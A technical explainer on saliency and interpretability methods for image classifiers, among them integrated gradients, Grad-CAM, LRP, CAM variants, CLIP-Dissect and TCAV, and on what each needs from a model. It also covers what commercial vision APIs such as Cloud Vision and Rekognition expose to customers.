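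The method has revealed at least one design fault. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan's group traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

Integrated gradients depends on the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline, the black parts of a photograph always get zero. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network) is zero. They acknowledge that it is not a valid input. No sentence produces this baseline, so a customer could not send it to an API that accepts only text.

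The straight-line path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that other paths keep completeness but may treat interchangeable inputs differently. Sundararajan's group proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats such inputs alike.

SmoothGrad averages gradients too, but over N copies of the input with random noise gᵢ added:

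SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ (gradient at x + gᵢ)

SmoothGrad takes N backward passes and is meant to remove the speckle that makes gradient maps hard to read. It only partly fixes saturation. At x = 2 in the example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes x below 1 about 16% of the time, so the averaged gradient is about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is practically zero.

### Grad-CAM

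A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position of an image. Each set produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps A¹, A² and so on of the last convolutional layer, and weights each by the average gradient of the class's logit S over its Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

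Suppose one feature map has an activation of 4 in its top left cell, another has an activation of 2 in its bottom right cell, and all other cells are zero. If their average gradients are 0.5 and −1 respectively, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. The final ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the saliency map shows only evidence in favour of the class.

Grad-CAM needs one backward pass, which stops at the last convolutional layer. The resulting map is coarse. If the layer has a 7 by 7 grid and the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel block. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation. Some related methods compute the weights αₖ without a backward pass but still need access to the feature maps.

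### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class's logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. In its ε version, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + ε)) × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the unit's activation, wᵢⱼ is its weight on unit j in the layer above, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the original two-pixel network, the logit of 2.2 goes entirely to the first hidden unit. That unit got 2.4 from the first pixel and −0.2 from the second, so these are the pixels' shares.

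The shares equal gradient × input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ancona and colleagues proved this always happens in ReLU networks whose units add no constant, or bias, to their sums. Users of LRP often choose other rules for some layers, such as one that gives positive weights extra influence.

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a baseline. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with a ratio of differences:

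m = (a − a′) / (z − z′)

Here z is the sum that enters the ReLU, a is the activation that leaves it, and a′ and z′ are the same quantities for the baseline. DeepLIFT works backward to each pixel, multiplying these ratios and the weights together, then multiplies the result by xᵢ − xᵢ′. In the saturation example, the sum goes from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so m = 0.5. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier stays at 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

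Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as another method that uses a baseline to handle saturation. But the ε version doesn't handle this example, because at x = 2 the hidden unit's activation is 0, so the output's constant of 1 absorbs all the relevance and x gets none.

Their main objection to LRP and DeepLIFT is that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different attributions. One such pair is:

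A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B both give 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for A, but 2 and −1 for B.

Someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer might not mind this. But an API customer cannot distinguish A from B by querying them, so no number of queries can recover DeepLIFT's attributions. Integrated gradients depends only on the scores, so a customer can in principle reconstruct it from queries.

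### Masks learned by optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi search for the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the class score collapse. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each position, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a heavily blurred version. The search minimises

λ × (total amount removed) + (class probability of the masked image)

"Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" uses "black box" to mean a function whose workings nobody understands. It assumes that the function can be differentiated, and says the method extracts information from the model "by computing its gradient". In the experiments, the search for a mask took 300 steps. Each step needed a backward pass from the softmax probability of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, through all its layers to the masked image and then to the mask. The mask had 28 by 28 = 784 values,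 so someone who could only query the model, and who estimated each gradient by changing one value at a time, would need 785 queries per step, or 235,500 in all.

As in activation maximisation, an unconstrained search for a mask finds artefacts. One mask produced swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp patterns to the sky instead of removing the pole. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem with jitter, a coarse mask and a total variation penalty.

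The learned mask describes an actual edit to the image, so it is easy to check with one query and no gradient. In one photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper. Covering the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas covering the area the learned mask indicated lowered it significantly.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network, the masking model, to draw the masks without a separate search for each photograph. They trained one masking model for each classifier on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. This long training requires a differentiable classifier and white-box access to it, because the gradient of the classifier's score passes back through the classifier to the mask and then into the masking model's weights. Only after training can the masking model produce a map in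 real time, using one forward pass.

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output. It fills the rest of the image with blurred and distorted versions of the same photograph, then penalises the squared change in the output and the size of the mask. They call SEAMS model-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but the output must be differentiable. The standard search runs for 2,000 steps, each with a backward pass, and takes about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

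Trędowicz and colleagues compared methods by keeping only the top 10% of pixels and filling in the others from their surroundings. For one vision transformer, the average probability of the correct class was 74.2% with SEAMS, 51.0% with integrated gradients and 14.3% with SmoothGrad. A 50-step version of SEAMS took about five seconds and reached 79.6%. SEAMS has an advantage in this test because it searches for pixels that preserve the output, while gradient maps measure sensitivity to small changes.

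The masks also varied between architectures. Masks for the same photograph on two networks overlapped by less than 15%, compared with 52% to 62% for repeated searches on one network. A customer who computes a mask on a freely available network therefore can't assume that it applies to the network behind an API.

### What each method must reach

Customers who received input gradients from the company could run some of these methods, but other methods also need hidden-layer values or a different backward pass.

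| Method | Backward passes | What it must reach | Would input gradients be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan's map | 1, or 10 with crops | Every layer, back to the pixels | Yes |
| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | 1, with a changed ReLU rule | Every layer, back to the pixels | No |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20–300 | Every layer, back to the pixels | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 1 per noisy copy | Every layer, back to the pixels | Yes |
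| Grad-CAM | 1 | The last convolutional layer and those above it | No |
| LRP | 1, with its own rule | Weights and activations in every layer | No |
| DeepLIFT | 1, with its own rule | Weights in every layer, and activations for input and baseline | No |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 300 | Every layer, back to the mask | Yes |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masks | Many in training, none afterwards | Every layer, during training | Yes |
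| SEAMS | 2,000 steps | Every layer below the chosen output | Yes, for a class probability |

### The sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. A plausible map may therefore contain no information about the network, so they proposed two tests to check whether a map depends on it.

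The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputes the map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The parameter test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights were randomised in 17 blocks, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test used only the small networks.

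Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed in the parameter test, even when every weight was random. In the label test, guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, and the absolute values of the maps stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. For a white digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradient is.

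Adebayo's group also showed how a saliency map can highlight edges even when the network's weights are random. In a single convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. This pattern is the same for every pixel within a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes at the edges.

### Replies to the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so trained and untrained networks might both reasonably respond to it, and their correct maps would be alike. They designed tasks in which the correct maps differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, one from each of two groups, and only the object from the first group determined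 the label. For an image of an espresso and a baboon, maps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test.

Yona and Greenfeld's result shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But they rely on a few example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo's group warned about, although Yona and Greenfeld knew the right answer in this case. Their result also doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one object, where the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

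Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the parameter test. The test often measures similarity with SSIM, an index that compares two images patch by patch. Two maps of unrelated random noise have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that outputs pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

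They also argue that randomising the top layers should change a faithful map only partly. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can make it relevant. In ResNet-34, which has connections that copy activations past some layers, the logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones after the researchers randomised a layer. When they replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the score much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did.

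These are good reasons not to rank methods by how far their maps change. But the argument about lower layers doesn't fully explain the result for guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no trained layer was left. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights, and they mention earlier work in which integrated gradients passed the test once it kept the signs. Adebayo's figures are consistent with this, so the remaining dispute over integrated gradients is mostly about whether a viewer would notice the signs.

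In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two repairs. One averages over noisy copies to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures whether a map becomes more complex after all the weights are randomized, rather than comparing maps.

Recent papers still use the parameter test but make weaker claims about what it shows. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to interpretability in general by using a randomised network as the null hypothesis of a statistical test, and it also considers passing such a test a low bar.

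*FedXCrop* (2026) shows why the results remain hard to interpret. In a test on 40 images of apple leaves, randomising the classifier layer of a plant disease network produced maps whose correlation with the originals was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad correlation fell to 0.32 or below only when earlier layers were randomised too. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. Binder's arguments allow a milder reading, because most layers were still trained and SmoothGrad's averaging removes the noise that makes other maps look different.

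An API customer can't run either of Adebayo's tests. The parameter test requires overwriting the weights, and the label test requires the training data and a second round of training. A customer who received a saliency map from the company could still test it by editing the photograph, as Fong and Vedaldi did with the truck.

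## Methods that skip backpropagation but read the model's internals

An ordinary forward pass computes every activation in a network, so a method that works from activations can skip the backward pass. Several well-known methods use no gradients but still can't run through an API, because API customers don't receive the activations.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for convolutional networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps, the network averages each one into a single number, and one layer of weights turns these averages into logits. If wₖ is the weight between the average of feature map Aᵏ and a class, the logit of that class is:

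S = Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aᵏ)

The order of averaging and weighting makes no difference to the result. CAM does the weighting first, which leaves a grid instead of a single number:

map = Σₖ wₖAᵏ

The average of this grid equals S. Suppose a network has two 2×2 feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1 for "chicken" and −1 and 3 for "cat".

| Cell | First feature map | Second feature map | Chicken map | Cat map |
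|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The chicken logit is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, which is also the average of the chicken map. Most of the evidence for "chicken" comes from the top left, and the bottom right counts against it. In one of Zhou's photographs, the "dome" map marks the round upper part of a building and the "palace" map marks the flat lower part.

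The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. This assumes each cell describes the part of the photograph underneath it, but a unit in a deep layer can respond to a much wider area.

CAM needs only the forward pass that produces the label. It uses the final feature maps and the last layer's weights, and a customer who sees only the logits can't work out either. The company could return the map with each answer with almost no extra computation.

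### The price of the architecture

Many networks of the time had several fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer, so no single weight linked a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers in AlexNet and VGGnet, two ImageNet classifiers, with a new convolutional layer, an averaging step and one layer of weights. They also removed some of GoogLeNet's later layers to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of a 7 by 7 one. They then trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million photographs.

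The changes raised the share of photographs given a wrong top label from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers brought AlexNet's error down to 44.9%. For these networks, a CAM map explains the altered classifier, not the original. Newer networks such as ResNet-50 already end in an average and one layer of weights, so CAM works on them without changes to the network.

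To test localisation, Zhou's group kept the cells above 20% of a map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On the ImageNet contest's test photographs, the altered GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a hand-tuned way of choosing boxes. The error was 46.4% for Simonyan's earlier gradient maps and 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes.

The finer grid seems to explain much of CAM's advantage. On the validation photographs, the original GoogLeNet's error was 49.3% with CAM and 50.6% with gradient maps. The altered GoogLeNet's error was 43.0% with CAM.

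*Grad-CAM* (2016) removed the need to alter or retrain the network by using gradients as the weights. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also work on unaltered networks, but they find the weights by experiment.

### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, switch off one feature map at a time and see how much the class score falls. *Cluster-CAM* (2023), a later paper on the same family of methods, gives the weight as:

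αₖ = (S − Sₖ) / S

Here Sₖ is the score with feature map k set to zero. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero as in Grad-CAM.

In the example above, the chicken logit falls from 2 to −1 without the first feature map and rises to 3 without the second. The weights are therefore 1.5 and −0.5, and the cells of the weighted sum are 6, 2.5, 0 and −1.5. CAM gave 8, 3, 0 and −3, which is nearly the same pattern.

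The two approaches differ more when a score has saturated. Suppose the score is the function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the average of one feature map and equals 2. The gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of 0. Removing the map lowers the score from 1 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of 1.

Removing one feature map at a time can also miss maps that contribute to the score. Suppose x is the sum of two feature-map averages, each equal to 1, and either one is enough to keep the score at 1. Removing either map then leaves the score unchanged, so both get a weight of zero.

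ResNet-50 has 2,048 final feature maps, so Ablation-CAM needs 2,048 altered runs and one unaltered run. Each altered run takes little compute because only the layers above the feature maps have to run again. But the investigator has to change values inside the network and restart it from there, so read-only access to the activations is not enough.

### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, use each feature map as a mask on the photograph. They enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, which gives a mask Hₖ. They then multiply the photograph X by the mask, pixel by pixel, and compare the class score with that of a baseline image X_b made of zeros:

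Cₖ = f(X × Hₖ) − f(X_b)

αₖ = exp(Cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Cⱼ)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose that masking with the example's first feature map gives a chicken logit 3 above the baseline, and masking with the second gives one 1 above it. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the cells of the resulting map are 3.5, 1.9, 0 and 0.4. CAM gave the bottom right cell −3, but here it counts slightly in favour of "chicken" because the exponentials make every weight positive. Feature maps from a ReLU have no negative values either, so the final ReLU has nothing to remove.

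The paper describes f as a probability in its definitions and as a logit in its algorithm. If f is a probability, two values can differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another, and the result would be close to a plain average of the feature maps. With logits, a difference of 8 makes one weight almost 3,000 times the other.

Score-CAM needs a full forward pass for every mask. With ResNet-50, it needs 2,050 passes per photograph, including one to obtain the feature maps and one for the baseline. That is far more than integrated gradients usually needs, so avoiding gradients doesn't necessarily reduce computation. *Cluster-CAM* likewise reports that gradient-free versions of CAM need hundreds or even thousands of forward passes.

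Only the masks depend on the network's internals. The masked photographs are ordinary inputs, so a customer could send them to an API and read the scores. The masks could come from a freely available network, but the map would then depend on how that network divides the photograph. RISE, a method that needs only queries, uses random masks instead.

### Reported results

Both papers use a measure called average drop, where lower is better. The researchers show the network only the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and record the percentage by which the class score falls, counting any rise as zero.

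Wang's group kept half the pixels of each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the average drop in VGG16's confidence. The drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 63.5% for Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks. On 500 photographs with fairly small objects, 63.7% of the total value of Score-CAM's maps fell inside the box around the object, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM does well on the first test partly because it chooses its weights in nearly the same way, by keeping a region and measuring the score. Wang and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance and averaged the class probability along the way. Score-CAM's lead was much smaller on this test, where lower is better. It scored 0.077 and Grad-CAM scored 0.089.

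Desai and Ramaswamy report that when they kept half the pixels with VGG16, the average drop was 34.5% for Ablation-CAM and 40.3% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50 and a fifth of the pixels, the two methods were almost level, at 31.0% and 31.7%. The researchers expected this because ResNet-50 has no extra layers between the averages and the logits. In such a network, the gradient already gives the exact weight of each feature map, so ablation has little to correct.

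The two papers disagree about Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Using VGG16 and half the pixels, Desai and Ramaswamy found it much worse than Grad-CAM (53.3% against 40.3%, where lower is better), while Wang's group found it slightly better (45.5% against 47.8%). Desai and Ramaswamy suspect that Grad-CAM++ did well in earlier tests because its maps covered a larger area. If the details of a test can reverse the order of two methods on the same network, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

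### Attention maps

A transformer has no convolutional feature maps of this kind. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, or vector. In every layer, each position collects information from the others. It gives every position j a weight, the attention weight, and adds up the positions' value vectors vⱼ in those proportions:

output of position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

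The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1 for each i. Many vision transformers include an extra position, the class token, from which the last layer computes the logits. The simplest attention map shows the class token's weight on each patch in the last attention layer, averaged over the layer's heads, which are sets of weights computed in parallel.

By the last layer, however, a patch's vector already contains information from other patches. Suppose the class token gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two patches. In the layer before, the first patch's vector got 0.9 of its information from the second patch and 0.1 from itself, while the second's came entirely from itself. Multiplying through both layers gives the first patch 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the second 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, which reverses their order. Attention rollout does this multiplication through all the layers. It also accounts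 for the connections that copy each vector past a layer, which returns some of the weight to the first patch.

Attention maps take one forward pass and no gradient, but they require the attention weights from inside the network, and rollout requires them from every layer. They also leave out the value vectors. If two patches' value vectors would add 0.1 and 2 to a logit at an attention weight of 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make their contributions 0.08 and 0.4, so the patch with less attention contributes more. The map is also the same for every class, because the network computes the attention weights before any logit. Some versions combine attention with gradients to get a separate map for each class, which requires a backward pass.

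### Naming what a unit responds to

All these maps show where the evidence is, but the viewer has to guess what it is. Other methods are meant to label each unit by comparing its activations with known content. In a convolutional network, "unit" here means a whole feature map.

Network Dissection, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe as the first automatic method of this kind, uses a collection of images called Broden in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts. The method enlarges a unit's feature map to the size of each image and marks the places where the activation is among the unit's highest 0.5% over the whole collection. It then compares the marked area with the area that people labelled with a concept such as "dog":

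IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The method counts the unit as a detector for the concept if the IoU (intersection over union) exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of 100 pixels each pass it if they share only 8 pixels (8/192 ≈ 0.042). But a much higher threshold would exclude common concepts, because the unit's area always covers 0.5% of the collection. A concept that covers 10% of all pixels can't have an IoU above 0.05, even if the unit never fires outside it.

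Network Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has labelled pixel by pixel. Oikarinen and Weng removed this requirement with CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts to produce similar vectors for an image and a text that belong together. *CLIP-Dissect* takes three inputs: the network under study, a set of unlabelled probing images and a list of words. It works as follows:

1. CLIP scores how well every word fits every probing image.
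2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records each unit's average activation for each image.
3. The program gives each unit the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

Suppose four images activate a unit at 9, 8, 1 and 0. If "dog" fits the first two images well and "grass" fits the first and third, the unit gets the label "dog". The best matching rule that Oikarinen and Weng tried uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. It favours words that fit all of them and penalises words that would fit any unit's images. On the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the ImageNet class names, this rule gave the correct label for 95.0%, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity between the unit's activations and the word's fit scores.

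Labels for hidden units are harder to check because the correct labels aren't known. People judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen units and found that 65.5% on average were a good match. The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

In *WWW*, Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024) also use CLIP, and try to explain what a unit detects, where in the photograph it detects it and why that matters for the answer. To name a unit, they take the 40 images that activate it most and score each word by its average CLIP similarity to those images, after subtracting their similarity to an empty phrase such as "a photo of". They keep every word that scores at least 95% of the top score. With about 80,000 nouns to choose from, *WWW* found the exact class name for 64.5% of ResNet-50's output units, compared with 45.6% for *CLIP-Dissect*. With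 Broden's list of 1,200 concepts, *CLIP-Dissect* did slightly better, at 10.8% against 9.1%.

Naming units this way requires no gradients, but the rest of *WWW* does. To find which units mattered for a photograph, Ahn and colleagues estimate how much the score would change if a unit's activation a fell to zero, which is nearly what Ablation-CAM measures. They approximate this change by |a × (gradient of the score with respect to a)|, which they can compute for all units with one backward pass. The approximation fails when the score has saturated, which is when ablation helps most.

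*NeurFlow* (2025) analyses groups of units instead of individual units. It looks for the most important units in each layer, groups them by the visual features they share, and traces how the groups in neighbouring layers interact.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from Kim and colleagues, starts with a concept the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects images of striped things and a set of random images, runs both through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction in which the classifier's score for "striped" increases fastest.

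Up to this point the method needs only activations. To test whether the concept affects the class, for each of many zebra photographs TCAV computes the gradient g of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations, then takes the dot product g · v. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (2, −1), the product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive product, regardless of how large each product is.

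The table lists what each method needs. Running a network always requires its weights, so the table includes "weights" only for methods that use them in their formulas.

| Method | Activations | Weights | Gradients | Labelled concepts | Probing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Final feature maps | Last layer | No | No | No |
| Ablation-CAM | Feature maps, which it must also alter | No | No | No | No |
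| Score-CAM | Feature maps, as masks | No | No | No | No |
| Attention maps | Attention weights | No | In some versions | No | No |
| Network Dissection | Yes | No | No | Yes, for every pixel | Yes |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | Yes | No | No | No, only a word list | Yes |
| *WWW*, naming units | Yes | No | No | No, only a word list | Yes |
| *WWW*, ranking units | Yes | No | Yes | No | For class averages |
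| TCAV | Yes | No | Yes | Example images of each concept | Images of the class |

An output unit's activation is the class score, so a customer of an API that returns class scores could run *CLIP-Dissect* on the output units, but not on hidden units. This would take one query per probing image, regardless of the number of classes.

### What a probing set assumes

A customer who does this still has to choose the probing images. Carnemolla and colleagues count a probing set as a separate form of access, alongside weights and activations, and the *CLIP-Dissect* results support them. The method named 95.0% of the output units correctly with photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 70.5% with Broden, and only 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The network, word list and matching rule were the same each time.

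The best result came from images of the same kind as the training data. Researchers who study a public ImageNet classifier can easily get such images, and the setup for the *WWW* code includes downloading ImageNet's training and validation images. A company that sells a classifier through an API may never disclose its training data.

The results also don't reveal when the images were poorly chosen, because some image always activates a unit most. Suppose a unit responds to rust on apple leaves and the probing set contains only street scenes. The highest activations might come from brick walls, and the method would label the unit "brick". That label correctly describes how the unit ranks the street scenes, but it doesn't help explain how the unit responds to apple leaves.

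*CLIP-Dissect* can sometimes name a concept that is missing from the images. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet *CLIP-Dissect* used it to name the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. Pictures of other things had apparently activated these units in a pattern that resembled CLIP's scores for the right word. Network Dissection could not do this, because a concept that is missing from the images always has an IoU of zero. But *CLIP-Dissect* still gave more than half of the dog and bird units a wrong name, even though the correct names were on the word list. The method also depends on CLIP's training, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may not work for specialised subjects such as astronomical images.

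A larger and more varied probing set is probably the best remedy. Adding Broden to the ImageNet photographs left the accuracy almost unchanged, at 95.4%, so irrelevant images do little harm as long as relevant ones are present. For a class probability, a customer can also check whether the set contains relevant images. If the highest-scoring of 10,000 photographs gets a probability of only 0.03, the set probably contains no good example of the class. A hidden unit's activation has no fixed scale, so a highest value of 3 could be strong or weak.

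## What commercial APIs return, and what they withhold

Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition are commercial services that label photographs. A customer sends a picture and gets back a list of labels with scores, but no activations, gradients or saliency map. The scores might be enough for explanation methods that only query the model, depending on which labels the service returns and how precisely it reports their scores.

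### Two image-labelling services

In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, Cloud Vision labels an image of a city street at night "street" with a score of 0.87294734, followed by "snapshot", "town", "night" and "alley". The API returns up to 10 labels unless the customer asks for a different number.

*DetectLabels*, AWS's reference page for Rekognition's labelling function, uses a picture of a lighthouse by the sea as an example. Rekognition returns the labels "lighthouse" with 98.4629% confidence, "rock" with 79.2097% and "sea" with 75.061%. It can return up to 1,000 labels, but by default it leaves out any with a confidence below 55%.

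| | Google Cloud Vision | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Default limit on labels | 10 | 1,000 |
| Minimum confidence | None in the sample request | 55%, adjustable from 0 to 100% |
| Precision of sample scores | 7 or 8 decimals, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3 or 4 decimals, in percent |
| Requesting a particular label | No field for it in the sample request | A filter on the detected labels |
| Location | None for labels | Boxes around common objects |
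| Model version in the response | No | Yes |

Neither service lets users request the score for "beach ball" regardless of its rank. Rekognition comes closest, with a filter that accepts up to 100 label names, according to AWS's *GeneralLabelsSettings*. But the filter only selects from the labels Rekognition has detected, so it can't return a score for any other label.

Rekognition's boxes show where an object is, while a saliency map shows which parts of the image the network relied on. To label a boat, for example, the network may have relied on the water around it.

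### What the scores mean

The five scores for the street add up to 4.09, and the three for the lighthouse add up to 253%, so they can't be softmax probabilities over all labels, whose total can't exceed 1. These services apparently score each label separately, so a photograph can be both a "street" and a "town". This avoids one difficulty with softmax, where a label's probability can rise merely because the scores for other labels fall.

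Classifiers of this kind often turn each logit z into a score with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If Rekognition does so, the lighthouse logit is the log-odds of its score, ln(0.984629 / 0.015371) ≈ 4.16. That would give a customer more information than softmax probabilities, which determine only the differences between logits. But Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* defines the score only as an overall score from 0 to 1, and AWS calls its score a level of confidence. A company may also adjust the scores after the network computes them.

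Some comparisons are reliable even if the customer doesn't know the formula that converts logits to scores. If a higher logit always gives a higher score, the patch whose removal lowers the score most also lowers the logit most. The sizes of the drops are less reliable, and so are methods that average scores over many edited pictures.

Several scores may also come from one measurement. In another AWS example, "flower", "plant" and "tulip" all have a confidence of 99.0562%. Rekognition arranges labels in a hierarchy and returns the broader categories of each label it detects, so "flower" and "plant" may have been given the score for "tulip". If a customer covers the petals and all three scores fall, that may be only one piece of evidence. Similarly, Google Cloud defines a label's "topicality", its relevance to the picture, separately from its score, but the two numbers are identical for all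 five labels in its street example.

Cloud Vision rates some kinds of content on five levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of giving a numerical score. It does this for violence and adult content in pictures, and for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise in faces. Google Cloud says the levels are meant to keep results stable when it upgrades its models, but they also hide small effects. Suppose "likely" covered internal scores from 0.6 to 0.8, and covering a toy sword lowered the violence score from 0.78 to 0.62. The customer would see "likely" both times and might conclude that the sword had no effect. A user whose picture a website has rejected as violent may well want an explanation, but the service gives less detail about violence than about streets and lighthouses.

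### When a label disappears

If a customer covers the lighthouse tower and "lighthouse" disappears from the results, its new confidence could be anything below the default threshold of 55%, a drop of between 43 and 98 percentage points from the original 98%. The customer knows that the tower matters but can't compare its importance with that of another region that also removes the label when covered. Setting the threshold to zero should help, although Rekognition still returns only labels it detects.

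Missing labels matter less for explaining a confident answer, because a large drop in its score is informative even when the exact size is unknown. They are a bigger obstacle to activation maximisation, because the chosen label is usually missing from the returned list when a search starts from noise.

A few decimals are enough to measure the effect of most edits to a photograph. If covering a patch lowers the lighthouse logit from 4.16 to 4.06, the sigmoid score falls visibly, from 98.46% to about 98.30%. Estimating a gradient one pixel at a time requires much finer measurements. In a standard image file, the smallest change to a pixel value is 1/255 of the full range. If the gradient entry is 0.001, this changes the logit by about 0.000004. The lighthouse score would change by 0.000006 percentage points, too little to appear in four decimals. The same change in logit would move Google's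 street score by about 0.0000004, which would appear in the seventh decimal, but only if the service always returned identical scores for the same image.

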